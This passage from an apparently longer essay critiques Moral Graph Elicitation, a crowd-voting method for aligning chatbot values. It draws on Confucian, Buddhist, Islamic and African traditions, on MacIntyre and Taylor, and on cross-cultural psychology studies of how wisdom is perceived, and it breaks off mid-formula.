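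The disagreement begins with what happens to the old rules once a person has adopted a wiser value. The designers define a wiser value as one that lets a person stop choosing by the old one. A learner who gives up French no longer needs its grammar rules, and neither does one who becomes fluent, but the fluent speaker still follows them. Confucius at 70 is like the fluent speaker. He keeps within the bounds without consulting them because he no longer wants to cross them.

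An awakened follower of the Buddha has also stopped clinging to rules, yet keeps the basic precepts more reliably than before. Al-Ghazali harshly criticised self-described Sufis who claimed to be so close to God that the religious law no longer applied to them. Some people have always dissented, including Buddhist tantric masters who broke the rules on purpose and wandering dervishes who scandalised respectable Muslims. Even so, all three traditions mainly teach that a mature person absorbs the rules.

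"Faith-anchored Personal Growth" could describe someone who has absorbed her religion's demands or someone who has set them aside, so agreement about it across countries might be misleading. If voters in Seoul, Colombo and Cairo all approved of this arrow, they might be picturing the first person, while some voters in Chicago pictured the second. They would agree on the arrow's direction but want different advice from ChatGPT.

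Al-Ghazali discussed abortion in the *Revival*, in the book on marriage. He allowed contraception but regarded abortion as an offence against something that already exists, and a graver one as the pregnancy goes on. Other Muslim jurists were more permissive about the early months. All of them thought the question had an answer that a woman could learn from the law. Even al-Ghazali, who wrote more about the inner life than almost any of them, would not have told her simply to consult her conscience.

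A Mu'tazilite could give her own judgment more weight, since she can recognise an injustice without consulting scripture. But the Mu'tazilites trusted reason because they thought it leads everyone to the same moral truths, so they would have had little sympathy for the idea that her answer only needs to be right for her.

For Buddhists, the difficulty is the phrase "personal growth". A person who practises well becomes kinder and calmer, and the Buddha adapted the training for the Vajjian monk, who found the rules overwhelming. But the practice ends with giving up the thought of being a self that has achieved something, so a card about growth could help a beginner and become an obstacle later. The moral graph could in principle show this with a further arrow, from personal growth to a value such as letting go of self-concern, but that would require voters who knew something about that stage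 and a story written for them.

Menkiti would have a stronger reason to reverse the arrow. On his account, someone becomes a person because others include them in shared rites and hold them to their duties. A girl who withdraws from those rites and duties to develop a private faith would lose her means of growing. Metz's objection to self-realisation also applies, because a girl who asks what would help her grow is asking about herself, when other people may have a claim on her.

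Gyekye would object to the premise of the comparison. He held that Akan morality rests on human wellbeing and doesn't come from divine commands, since traditional Akan religion had no revealed scripture. On this view, neither adherence to a religion nor growth within it is the test of a good choice. African scholars disagree about this too. John Mbiti, a Kenyan theologian, began his best-known book by calling Africans "notoriously religious" and saw religion in every part of traditional life.

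On both arrows, Mencius is closer to the American crowd than to Xunzi, so these verdicts don't support a simple contrast between a West that values inner growth and other cultures that value obedience.

### Who is wise enough to vote?

All four traditions would object more strongly to the choice of judges than to the idea that one value can be wiser than another. Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants could evaluate moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves", and they considered this encouraging. Many of the thinkers discussed here believed that a person has to live through a change to judge it.

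Menkiti wrote that it is easy to imagine an 18-year-old who is a giant in mathematics, but hard to imagine one who is a moral giant. He quoted a proverb that an old man sees more sitting down than a young man can see standing up. In the *Analects*, when someone asks Confucius about a man whom everyone in the village likes, he says that this isn't enough, and that it would be better if the good villagers liked the man and the bad ones didn't. Counting every villager's vote equally wouldn't distinguish the approval of good villagers from that of bad ones.

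In one of the discourses Thanissaro Bhikkhu recommends on how to recognise a wise person, the Buddha says that you learn about people's virtue by living with them for a long time, their honesty by dealing with them, their endurance in times of trouble and their wisdom in discussion. Participants in the trial, by contrast, had only a few sentences about an invented stranger to go on.

Al-Ghazali listed four ways to discover one's own faults. The best is to study under a spiritual master who can see them. Failing that, a person can ask an honest friend, listen to what enemies say, or watch other people and look for the same faults in oneself. Enemies are useful because they have no reason to flatter. Confucius thought he could find a teacher in any group of three people walking together, because he could copy what was good in the others and correct in himself what was bad in them. So both men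 thought that ordinary people who weren't wise could still help someone improve.

The designers also want experience to count, but they use the votes to identify who has it. The older traditions pick their judges first, by age, training or holiness. Elders and spiritual masters chosen this way can protect their own power, and a master's students are the least likely people to say that he isn't wise. The judges were also nearly always men. Eno notes that the *Analects* discusses the duties of sons and seems to assume that only men matter in public life.

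A crowd that is half women can notice things about obedience that a council of elders never had to notice. It can also approve of a change that none of its members has tried. One extra question per story, asking voters whether they have ever lived by both values, would show how often this happens.

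## MacIntyre's argument that standards of rationality belong to traditions

Confucius and al-Ghazali both wanted properly trained people to judge moral growth, but a Confucian teacher and a Sufi master would train those judges differently. Anyone choosing between the two kinds of judge would need a standard, which they too would have learned from someone. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took up this problem in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He argued that people learn what counts as a good reason from a tradition, by which he meant an argument that continues over time and has its own standards of reasoning.

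If MacIntyre is right, the 500 Americans in the trial judged wisdom by standards they had learned as Americans, and there is no neutral way to decide whether those standards were the right ones. But MacIntyre also thought that people can discover, by their own standards, that a rival tradition is better than theirs. The moral graph's definition of "wiser" comes partly from this idea.

### Why there is no neutral referee

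MacIntyre starts from disputes about justice that never seem to end. One person thinks it is unfair that some people are much richer than others, and another thinks people may keep whatever they acquired lawfully. MacIntyre thinks they can't settle their dispute because they also disagree about practical reasoning, the way people work out what to do.

Aristotle thought that someone who cleverly pursues the wrong aims lacks practical wisdom. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that desires set our ultimate aims and reason only helps us achieve them. An Aristotelian can therefore call the wish for unlimited wealth unreasonable in itself, while a follower of Hume can criticise it only by appealing to something else that people want or approve of.

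Some reasons also depend on having a role. MacIntyre imagines a hockey player in the last seconds of a game who sees a teammate in a better position to score. If she has judged the situation correctly, she must pass, whatever she feels like doing. He thought Aristotle saw a citizen's whole life this way. A chatbot that asked the player what she found meaningful about passing might get an interesting answer that left out her reason for doing it, which was that she was on the team.

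Philip Quinn's 1991 review describes MacIntyre's book as, in effect, a tale of three cities: classical Athens, medieval papal Rome and Presbyterian Edinburgh. In each, people developed standards of reasoning over generations by answering objections and repairing what failed. MacIntyre accepted that all traditions share basic logic, but he thought logic alone could not settle their disagreements. Any test that went beyond logic would come from one of the traditions it was supposed to rank.

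Liberals have often claimed to offer such a test, or at least a fair framework in which individuals can pursue their own ideas of a good life. MacIntyre replied that this framework has its own idea of a good life, in which individuals choose for themselves, and that liberalism has become one more tradition. He also described votes, consumer choices and opinion surveys as ways liberal societies add up individual preferences.

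That last description only partly fits the moral graph, because its designers ask people which value is wiser, not which they prefer. But each participant still comes to the interview as an individual with a personal sense of what matters, and every vote counts equally. MacIntyre would recognise both features as part of that tradition.

### How a tradition can lose an argument

MacIntyre argued that a tradition can fail by its own standards. Its members may find that they can't solve a problem they think important, and that every attempt to solve it creates new contradictions. He called this an epistemological crisis. Because traditions can fail in this way, he rejected the relativist view that, without a neutral standard, nobody can show one tradition to be better than another.

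He had first described such crises in a 1977 essay, *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, which begins with examples from ordinary life. A man believes his employers value him highly, and then they fire him. Another applies to join a club whose members he believes are his close friends, and one of them blocks his membership. Each man has to reinterpret years of friendly remarks. MacIntyre also uses Hamlet, who comes home to find his father dead and his mother married to his uncle, and has to work out what happened. To get out of a crisis, a person needs a new story that explains why the old beliefs once made sense and how they could have been so misleading.

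Whole traditions can also get stuck on a problem. Sometimes their members solve it with their own resources, but sometimes members of a rival tradition have a solution and can also explain why the older tradition was bound to get stuck there. Those who understand this explanation have a reason to switch traditions that doesn't depend on a neutral standard, because the problem was theirs and they can see by their own standards that someone else has solved it.

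MacIntyre's main example is Thomas Aquinas, who taught at the University of Paris in the thirteenth century. Theologians there had inherited Augustine's Christianity, in which sin has damaged the human will and nobody becomes good without God's grace. Scholars were also reading new translations of Aristotle, who lived before Christianity and had explained nature, knowledge and virtue without it. Some of his conclusions, such as that the world had no beginning, contradicted Christian teaching. The Augustinians could condemn Aristotle, but they had no comparable account of how people learn about nature.

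Aquinas knew both traditions well enough to argue from inside either. He gave the Augustinians Aristotle's account of how people acquire knowledge and good habits, and he addressed two problems that he thought Aristotle had left unsolved. Aristotle said that everyone aims at happiness, but the happiness he described depends partly on luck and ends at death. Aquinas answered that only the knowledge of God can fully satisfy that aim. Aristotle had also struggled to explain why people who know what is good so often do something else. To explain this, Aquinas could appeal to Augustine's idea of the will, for which the Greeks had no exact equivalent.

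According to MacIntyre, the result was better than either tradition alone, and followers of both had reasons of their own to accept it. Many took a long time to accept it. In 1277, three years after Aquinas died, the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, some of them close to his. The Church did not declare him a saint until 1323. If the theologians of Paris had voted in 1277, they might well have drawn the arrow away from his view. An early vote can therefore fail to identify the winner, even by MacIntyre's standards.

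### What the reader of a short story has missed

In the story about discipline and astronomy, the narrator has a small crisis when the discipline they believed in wears them out. But they never explain why discipline had seemed to be the key to success, or why it was bound to fail. Someone who still believed in discipline could say that the narrator needed a rest or a better routine. By MacIntyre's test, the story shows that one person was unhappy with discipline but does not weaken the case for it.

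The Christian participant told a better story by this measure. Her willingness to have an abortion in college conflicted with standards she already held, and she could explain it by her fear and self-concern. But a woman who had left a strict church could tell a similar story, that she used to oppose abortion because she feared her parents. Each woman can explain her own past, so a convincing life story can't by itself show which value is wiser.

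A voter also lacks experience of the practice that gives a value its point. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever child who doesn't want to learn, by offering sweets for playing and more for winning. At first the child has every reason to cheat. With luck, the child later comes to enjoy the analysis and the competition for their own sake, and cheating would then spoil the game. MacIntyre concluded that people without experience of a practice can't judge what is good in it. A voter who has never stuck with anything difficult would be like the child before the first game.

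Klingefjord and colleagues found that people readily judged changes in values that they had never made themselves. These people may have considered what the narrator's problem was and whether the new value solved it. Or they may have approved because the narrator ended up as a kind of person they had learned to admire, someone enthusiastic and free of routine, regardless of how the narrator changed.

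Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some voters a version that keeps the happy enthusiast but cuts the exhaustion and the reasons. A sharp drop in approval would show that the transition mattered to voters, while little change would probably mean they had been recognising an ideal. The trial had no such comparison. Voters seem more likely to have been recognising an ideal in the astronomy story, because it gives them so little of a transition to assess.

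MacIntyre's objection has limits, though. Some voters had surely raised children or burned out at work, and the story may have reminded them of that experience. MacIntyre also used *Hamlet* to explain his idea, so he can't have thought that fiction teaches nothing about a crisis. But the astronomy story is only about 110 words long, so it may teach much less than a play that runs for about four hours.

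### Taylor's comparison of two positions

Charles Taylor argued in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989) that people can often show a moral change to be a gain without appealing to an outside standard. His argument builds on MacIntyre's 1977 essay. Klingefjord and colleagues credit their idea of moral learning to a 1995 collection by Taylor that reprints the 1989 essay.

Taylor describes three ways of making the case. In one, the new position explains difficulties that holders of the old one already recognised. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it, and looked in vain for whatever pushed a cannonball after it left the cannon. In Galileo's physics, the ball needed no push to keep moving, which solved the problem and explained why the search had failed.

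In another kind of argument, the new position succeeds in a way that the old one can't explain. Taylor's moral example is the status of women. Once people accepted that women had some claim to equal treatment, opponents had to justify exceptions, for example by claiming that women were too weak or less able. Many of these claims collapsed when women did the things they supposedly couldn't do. This kind of argument can work across cultures because it relies on results that both sides can see. A story written by GPT-4 can't supply such results, since nothing in it happened.

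The remaining way, which is the closest to a transition story, is to show directly that someone has overcome a confusion. Taylor imagines a boy, Pete, who screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he dimly feels that the family owes him more as the eldest. When he recognises this assumption, he can't defend it and gives it up. He is confident that he has grown because he knows how the change came about.

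This works only if Pete rejects the assumption once he recognises it. In Bhubaneswar, where Shweder found that eldest sons had special duties when a father died, a boy might say on reflection that being the eldest does matter. That would not excuse screaming, but recognising his assumption could lead him to take his position more seriously, whereas Pete gives his up. So even a change that seems to justify itself can depend on what a person's upbringing has made him willing to defend.

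Taylor also sets a condition that the trial didn't test. A change counts as a gain if people can tell a convincing story of moving from the first position to the second, but not an equally plausible story of moving back. The trial's method requires only the first story, and the reversed story about the telescope shows how easy it is to write the second. By Taylor's condition, then, the astronomy story doesn't show that the change it describes was a gain.

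A defender of the arrow could fairly reply that Taylor had real changes in mind and that anyone can invent a plausible story, but this objection applies equally to both stories. The designers would need to study people who have actually moved between the two values, in both directions, and find out whether one group can explain the other's change as a mistake.

Taylor's arguments are also more modest than a ranking. They are meant to show people who hold one position that another is better, and they leave open whether a third is better still. He quotes MacIntyre's remark that the most anyone can claim is "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far". A single arrow between two values can be equally modest. Choosing a winner with PageRank and training a model on it implies a stronger claim, unless the designers keep reopening the vote.

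He admits that reason may be unable to settle disagreements between some cultures, and says that we understand almost nothing of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs. But he thinks nobody can know which disagreements are hopeless until people have tried the arguments.

### Nussbaum, Williams and the overlap between traditions

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who also draws on Aristotle, reviewed MacIntyre's book in The New York Review of Books in 1989. She argued that it fails its own test at the most important point, because MacIntyre explains why adding Aristotle's ideas improved Augustine's Christianity but never why a follower of Aristotle should become a Christian. Aristotle thought that most people could live well with enough education, resources and effort, and that someone who took no pleasure in food or sex was hardly human. Nussbaum argued that a follower of Aristotle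 would therefore find Augustine's doctrine of original sin crazy.

Nussbaum suspected that MacIntyre was relying on the Church's authority where he needed an argument. MacIntyre says that the central human experience of morality is our inability to live by it, and he treats this as support for the doctrine of original sin. Nussbaum replied that this wasn't a central experience even for Christians until the Church taught them to see themselves that way. If so, the doctrine helped to produce the experience that MacIntyre offers as evidence for it. Critics of therapeutic culture have a similar doubt about the American vote.

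Nussbaum's own alternative offers the moral graph's designers some help. Aristotle began with situations everyone faces, such as the fear of death or strong bodily appetites, and asked what it would mean to handle each one well. People who disagree about courage can then at least know they are discussing the same thing. GPT-4 tried something similar when it named what discipline and curiosity were both "really about", but its answer, achievement and personal growth, already favours one idea of a good life. Nussbaum's method would start from a more neutral description, such as that everyone sometimes has to do things they would rather not do, and discipline would look much stronger as an answer to that.

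She also pointed out that Aristotle collected ideas from other places. He discussed customs from Persia, Sparta and Cyme, a city in Asia Minor whose law automatically convicted a murder suspect if the accuser could produce enough witnesses from his own family. Aristotle called this law stupid, and people who grew up elsewhere can see why. He said that people seek the good and not simply the ways of their ancestors.

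MacIntyre could accept much of this, because his best example depends on borrowing. But the more traditions overlap, the harder it is to say which one a person's standards belong to. A banker in Lagos may have learned about duty from Yoruba grandparents, an Anglican school and an American business course. She may be able to see a decision from each of these perspectives, and a crowd that includes many people like her is better able to compare values than MacIntyre's account suggests.

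The English philosopher Bernard Williams, writing in the London Review of Books, doubted that traditions differ about practical reasoning itself. Two people can disagree about whether patriotism is a good reason for doing something and still reason in the same basic way. He also asked how we could understand people in another tradition without first assuming that they share some of our standards. If Williams is right, a voter in Chicago and a voter in Bhubaneswar disagree about particular reasons but could learn to follow each other's.

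Williams added that if liberalism is a tradition, it deserves the same chance as other traditions to correct its mistakes and learn from its rivals. Liberals could therefore defend an arrow in the moral graph by showing that it solves a problem people elsewhere recognise as their own.

### What a vote would need to pass the test

The obvious improvement is to choose judges who have lived by both values. John Stuart Mill proposed something like this in the nineteenth century, when he said that only people who know two pleasures can judge which is higher. Taylor objected that preferring something, even after experiencing both options, doesn't show that it is better.

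Most people who have lived by two values have given one of them up, so their votes may also simply reflect which way people have been moving. The Pew Research Center's survey of 2023 and 2024 found about six former Christians in the United States for every convert to Christianity. If everyone in both groups voted for the position they had ended up in, leaving Christianity would win with 86% of the vote. In a country where Christianity was growing quickly, the same procedure could give the opposite result. Leaving a religion isn't the same as moving from religious adherence to personal growth, but votes on that move could also reflect how many people had gone in each direction.

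Researchers could recruit equal numbers of people who had moved from one value to the other in each direction, along with some who still live by both. Each person could then explain the other group's change, and members of that group could say whether they recognise themselves in the explanation. Mars Hill Audio reprints a passage in which MacIntyre says that understanding a tradition means trying to give the account that one of its adherents would give. By that standard, people who believe in discipline should write the discipline card and approve the story in which discipline is judged less wise.

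The most important votes would come from people who hold the losing value. According to one of their descriptions of the 89% figure, Klingefjord and colleagues asked this group, and those people accepted the winning value. If that description is accurate, the result is the trial's best evidence that the arrows pass MacIntyre's test. But someone who gives up a value after seeing a card and answering a survey question may return to it the next week, so researchers would have to ask again after the person had tried living by the new one.

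Some comparisons would produce no arrow, because MacIntyre allowed that two traditions can both flourish for centuries without either running into a problem that the other could solve. Even where nearly all the judges agreed, he would care more about their reasons than about the count. If eleven of twelve people who had lived by both values said that curiosity had solved a problem that discipline couldn't, he would still want to hear the twelfth person's reasons.

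## Who counts as wise in twelve countries

If people learn from their tradition what counts as a good reason, as MacIntyre argued, people from different traditions might also disagree about who is wise. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) looked for such disagreement in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*. They expected cultural differences but found mostly agreement.

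### Ten people and 19 characteristics

Between 2019 and 2021, the researchers surveyed 2,707 people in 16 groups. The paper's title refers to twelve countries, but its methods section and the University of Waterloo's *People seen as wise share these characteristics, according to a new study* both list 11: Canada, the United States, Ecuador, Peru, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Morocco, South Africa and Slovakia. Local teams used convenience samples, recruiting whoever they could reach. In the Americas, these were university students. Other samples included the Meitei, a minority people in India, and speakers of isiZulu and Sepedi in South Africa.

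Participants compared ten people: a scientist, a doctor, a schoolteacher, a politician, a fair person, a very religious person, people aged 75, 45 and 12, and themselves. Each participant was given one of the ten at random and compared that person with the other nine. They imagined both people facing a difficult choice with no clear right or wrong answer, then said which was more likely to do each of 19 things, such as "think logically" or "care for others' feelings". Each participant made up to 171 comparisons (9 × 19), though the Japanese sample and two Indian ones had a shorter version. Finally, participants rated how wise each person was.

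People in some countries choose high numbers on surveys whatever the question. Comparing people in pairs avoids this common problem, because rating the doctor as more logical than the teacher also means rating the teacher as less logical.

Rudnev and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding answers that tend to rise and fall together, and found two groups of characteristics. The first, which they called "reflective orientation", covers thinking before acting, thinking logically and in many ways, controlling emotions, and applying knowledge and experience. The second, "socio-emotional awareness", covers caring about others' feelings, noticing one's own, considering other perspectives, and recognising that one might be wrong.

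The researchers grouped their samples into eight regions, and both dimensions appeared in all of them. Participants in different regions agreed almost perfectly about who was reflective, with an average correlation of 0.97 between regional rankings, and the doctor and the scientist scored highest. They agreed somewhat less about who was emotionally aware (0.81), where the fair person and the teacher scored highest.

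Some of this agreement may reflect status. Doctors and scientists have prestige nearly everywhere, and the researchers link their result to older findings that countries rank occupations similarly. The regions might have disagreed more if the list had included a village elder, a monk and a traditional healer.

### How the two dimensions combine

Reflective orientation had a correlation of 0.47 with ratings of wisdom, and socio-emotional awareness had one of 0.23. A person who seemed more caring therefore also tended to seem wiser. But the two dimensions had a correlation of 0.69 with each other, so the researchers fitted a model to separate them. With R for reflective orientation and S for socio-emotional awareness, both measured from the average, the result was roughly

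wisdom = 0.51R − 0.15S + 0.09(R × S)

One extra unit of S therefore changes the wisdom rating by −0.15 + 0.09R.

| How reflective the person seems (R) | Effect of one extra unit of S |
|---|---|
| −2 | −0.33 |
| 0 | −0.15 |
| 2 | +0.03 |

Emotional awareness counts very slightly in favour of someone who already seems highly reflective and against everyone else. For example, participants saw the scientist and the teacher as about equally reflective and the teacher as more emotionally aware, yet they rated the scientist wiser. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people may admire someone who gives money away indiscriminately but not consider that person wise.

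It would be easy to read too much into the minus sign. Without the last term in the model, the effect of S follows from the three correlations:

(0.23 − 0.47 × 0.69) / (1 − 0.69²) = −0.18

Participants saw caring people as wiser overall because they also saw them as reflective. Once the model accounts for how reflective people seemed, those who seemed more caring no longer seemed wiser. This does not mean participants thought kindness makes a person foolish.

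Reflective orientation raised wisdom ratings in every region. With reflective orientation held constant, socio-emotional awareness had no clear effect in North America, South America or Morocco, and a negative effect in China, India, Slovakia, South Africa, and Korea and Japan combined. This is roughly the opposite of the result to expect if Asians gave more credit for emotional awareness than Americans do. But the two dimensions were also most strongly correlated in the five regions with a negative effect, at 0.75 to 0.88, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 in the other three. The negative effects may therefore reflect how closely people there associate the two dimensions, and be weak evidence of how much they value socio-emotional awareness.

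### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing everywhere?

These comparisons make sense only if the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, a property called measurement invariance. Psychologists usually test for it with a model of how people answer each item:

answer = intercept + loading × dimension + error

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the dimension, and the intercept is the answer expected when the dimension is at zero. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

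- Configural: the same items belong to the same dimensions in every group.
- Metric: the loadings are equal too, so researchers can compare how the dimension relates to other things, such as ratings of wisdom.
- Scalar: the intercepts are also equal, so researchers can compare the groups' averages.

A measure with metric but not scalar invariance across two groups is like a pair of thermometers, one in Celsius and one in kelvin. A rise of 10 is the same change in temperature on both, but a reading of 20 is a different temperature on each.

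Rudnev and colleagues tested how much worse their model fitted the data as they held more of its parameters equal across the eight regions. They measured fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, and considered values above 0.9 acceptable.

| What the model holds equal across regions | CFI | Fall from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Which items belong to which dimension (configural) | 0.922 | – |
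| All loadings except those of three items (partial metric) | 0.912 | 0.010 |
| All loadings (full metric) | 0.901 | 0.021 |

A common rule rejects the stricter model if the CFI falls by more than 0.010. By that rule, full metric invariance failed and partial metric invariance passed right at the limit. The rule is only a convention. *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* allows a fall of 0.02, which the full model still slightly exceeds. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses the stricter limit but notes that researchers have not agreed on the best cut-offs. It also allows a second index, RMSEA, to change by up to 0.015, and the full model's RMSEA changed by only 0.003.

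The three items that the researchers had to free were about considering someone else's perspective, being aware of bodily expressions, and paying attention to what nature or divinity is telling you. The Meitei, isiZulu and Sepedi samples stood apart from the rest on the item about nature or divinity. The researchers speculate that these more traditional communities place more emphasis on nature and the divine. This item is the closest to Shweder's ethic of divinity, so his work would lead us to expect a difference here.

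Chinese participants associated considering another person's perspective with emotional awareness and, slightly, with less reflection. Indian participants associated it with reflection and hardly at all with emotional awareness. A story about someone who learns to see the other side of a quarrel might therefore strike Chinese readers as being about kindness and Indian readers as being about clear thinking, even if both groups approve of it.

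The researchers could not test scalar invariance, because comparing people in pairs fixes the intercepts at zero. They can say that Moroccans and Slovaks rank the doctor and the teacher similarly, but not whether Moroccans rate people in general higher on reflection than Slovaks do.

In the first study of *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked 230 Chinese and 239 American participants to think about a conflict of their own or a close friend's, then rate how useful various ways of reasoning would be. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Chinese averages were 3.92 for their own conflicts and 3.97 for a friend's, and the American averages were 3.58 and 3.74. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating this gap as evidence that the Chinese participants reasoned more wisely, because Chinese and American participants with the same overall level of wise reasoning would be expected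 to answer differently about considering other perspectives and about taking an outsider's view.

Psychologists often skip these tests. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports that researchers had tested invariance in only 4% of 929 group comparisons, and that only 26% of 174 new tests reached the scalar level. Some psychologists think invariance is the wrong standard for comparing cultures. In *The mismeasure of culture*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) trace the standard to worries about fairness in high-stakes tests of individuals and propose another way to check that a measure is valid across groups. Researchers replying in *The mismeasure of comparability* agree that invariance shouldn't be a precondition for comparing groups but doubt the proposed alternative.

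Passing the test doesn't prove a questionnaire measures the same thing everywhere either, as Bratt (2025) points out. A questionnaire that leaves out part of what some people mean by wisdom can still pass, because its remaining items can work the same way in every country.

Rudnev and colleagues dropped three of their 19 items before the main analysis. One was to "disengage from the situation and let it unfold as it does", which had little to do with either dimension. Another was to show pride in oneself, the only item on which a high score suggested less wisdom. Dropping the items was reasonable, and the key results hardly changed when the researchers put them back.

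Still, both items touch on ideas that researchers have found in Chinese-speaking societies. In 2001 the psychologist Shih-ying Yang reported that Taiwanese people included modesty and unobtrusiveness in their idea of wisdom, and a 2018 study by Hu and colleagues found that Chinese ideas of wisdom included spiritual disengagement. An item that fits neither dimension may belong to a third, but a single question isn't enough to show this. Rudnev and his colleagues accept this possibility and conclude only that there are at least two dimensions.

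### Why earlier studies found differences

In *The concept of wisdom*, Takahashi and Bordia (2000) asked people in the United States, Australia, India and Japan to judge the similarity of seven words, including "wise", "experienced", "knowledgeable" and "discreet". Americans and Australians grouped "wise" with "experienced" and "knowledgeable", while Indians and Japanese put it closest to "discreet".

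This contrast could be real and still not appear in the newer survey. One of the 19 items, "think before acting or speaking", fairly describes discretion, but it counted towards reflective orientation, as did applying knowledge. An American who admires the doctor's knowledge and a Japanese person who admires her discretion would both give her a high score on the same dimension.

The choice of questions can also change which dimensions appear. In *A cross-comparative international study on the concept of wisdom*, Sánchez-Escobedo (2014) asked nearly 800 adolescents in Latvia, Lithuania, Mexico, South Korea and the United States what wise men and wise women are like. The three main traits were being charismatic, goal-oriented and unconventional, which don't closely resemble Rudnev's two dimensions. Differences by gender were more consistent than differences between countries.

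Other researchers have measured how wisely people reason, rather than who seems wise. In *Aging and Wisdom* (2012), Grossmann, Karasawa and colleagues asked 411 people aged 25 to 75 in Michigan and the Tokyo area to discuss newspaper stories about conflicts between groups and letters to an advice columnist about personal conflicts. Coders gave higher scores to people who considered each side, admitted the limits of their knowledge or looked for a compromise. Older Americans scored higher than younger ones, with a correlation between age and score of 0.53 for group conflicts and 0.24 for personal ones. The Japanese scores showed no such link with age, and younger and middle-aged Japanese people outscored Americans of the same age.

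The researchers suggest that Japanese people learn early to prevent conflicts, while Americans have more conflicts and keep learning from them. If so, a story about someone who learns to compromise at 60 would be more typical of an American life than a Japanese one, even if people in both countries think compromise is wise.

As with Kohlberg's interviews, the scores depended on what the researchers counted as wise. Coders gave credit for predicting that a conflict would be resolved, and Americans of all ages did this more often than Japanese people. The researchers concede that focusing on resolving conflicts may not be a universal part of wise reasoning.

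### Is it wiser to decide alone?

A later study by many of the same researchers comes closer to a vote on values. In *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025) gave 3,517 adults in 12 countries everyday dilemmas, such as one in which a farmer must decide whether to help a neighbour prepare his field, although the farmer's own harvest will suffer. Participants chose the wisest way for him to decide: follow his gut feeling, reason on his own, take his friends' advice, or do what most strangers recommend when he describes the problem anonymously.

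In most samples in the main stage, people judged private reasoning the wisest. Between 36% and 61% chose it, while 9% to 19% chose friends' advice. In interviews with the Shipibo of Peru and the Shiwiar of Ecuador, two Indigenous peoples of the Amazon, about 71% of choices also favoured private reasoning or gut feeling. When participants said which method they would use themselves, those in samples where people saw themselves as more defined by their relationships chose advice more often, but most still preferred to decide for themselves.

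This is good evidence against the idea that only Westerners admire independent judgment, and it offers some support for the many autonomy values in the American moral graph. The wording of the options doesn't explain the result. In the main stage, the person taking advice had to follow it even against their own reasoning, which makes advice sound foolish. When the researchers later removed that condition in six samples, about 74% of choices still favoured deciding alone.

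But participants could choose only friends and strangers as advisers. The list left out parents, elders, priests and sacred texts, which Confucius, al-Ghazali and the Christian participant in the American trial would have wanted on it. Private reasoning can also lead to traditional conclusions. For example, a son who thinks carefully by himself may decide that he owes his father obedience.

The result is also mildly awkward for Moral Graph Elicitation, which trains a chatbot on what most strangers think. Only 3% to 16% thought it wisest to do what most strangers recommend.

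### Agreeing about the person but not the value

Rudnev's survey is the strongest evidence against a deep cultural difference in the idea of wisdom. If "wise" meant obedient in one country and independent in another, people's comparisons should have followed different patterns, and they mostly didn't. This makes it more likely that people in Morocco or Slovakia would understand the question at the end of a transition story about whether the narrator became wiser. Their votes would still need a separate invariance test.

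However, participants never learned what the difficult choice was or what anyone decided. Suppose people in two countries agree that a doctor is wise because she thinks before she speaks and cares how others feel. The Christian girl from the American trial then asks her about abortion. People in one country may expect a wise doctor to say the decision is the girl's own, while people in the other may expect her to say the child's life comes first. Their agreement about what makes a person wise gives no reason to prefer either answer.

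One result seems to favour the arrow from religious adherence to personal growth. Across the whole survey, participants considered themselves more reflective than the very religious person, although 80% of the Moroccans and 77% of the South Africans said that religion was important in their own lives. But the survey described some people in more detail than others. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which funded related work, the doctor "has been healing people for fifteen years", while the religious person was only "very religious", which may suggest a zealot. The survey also didn't ask participants to compare this person with a believer who grows through faith.

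The arrow from discipline to curiosity fits the survey less well. In every region, the characteristics that best predicted a high wisdom rating included controlling one's emotions, thinking logically and applying experience. The narrator of the astronomy story gives up a routine to follow an enthusiasm, and the story shows little self-control or careful thought. The narrator was arguably wiser before the change by this standard, which the North American students in the survey shared. American voters in the trial nevertheless decided that the narrator had become wiser.

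## How a cross-national test of value upgrades would work

People in different countries may agree about who seems wise and still vote differently on which values are wiser. In 2023, the designers of Moral Graph Elicitation planned to test this. *OpenAI x DFT* estimated that a global run with 100 cases would cost $50,000 for participants and computing. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still treated the question as open, and nobody seems to have published a multi-country run since then.

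*Research Applications*, an undated list of projects from the designers at the Meaning Alignment Institute, includes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training an open-source model. "Synthetic" presumably means that a language model supplies values or votes. That may produce good training data, but it can't show whether people abroad agree with Americans.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore which values should come first in particular situations. This is the closest study to a trial abroad, but it did not ask whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. The researchers also had language models play members of these communities. The models gave a narrower range of values than real people did and resembled some subgroups more than others,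 so a test of neutrality needs human voters.

### How much do values differ between countries?

There would be little point in such a test if people everywhere held much the same values, and there is good evidence that they largely do. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed questionnaires to measure how important people find values such as tradition and benevolence. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared the answers of representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, teachers from 56 countries and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (roughly, concern for everyone's welfare) usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at least 0.80 with the ranking for all samples combined.

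If people nearly everywhere rank self-direction above tradition, they may well accept the American graph's arrow from religious adherence to personal growth. That ranking supports the graph only indirectly, because what people find important may differ from what they think wise.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much people's values depend on their country. They used three sets of surveys, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement between countries. The usual way to measure this is

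share of variation between countries = B / (B + W)

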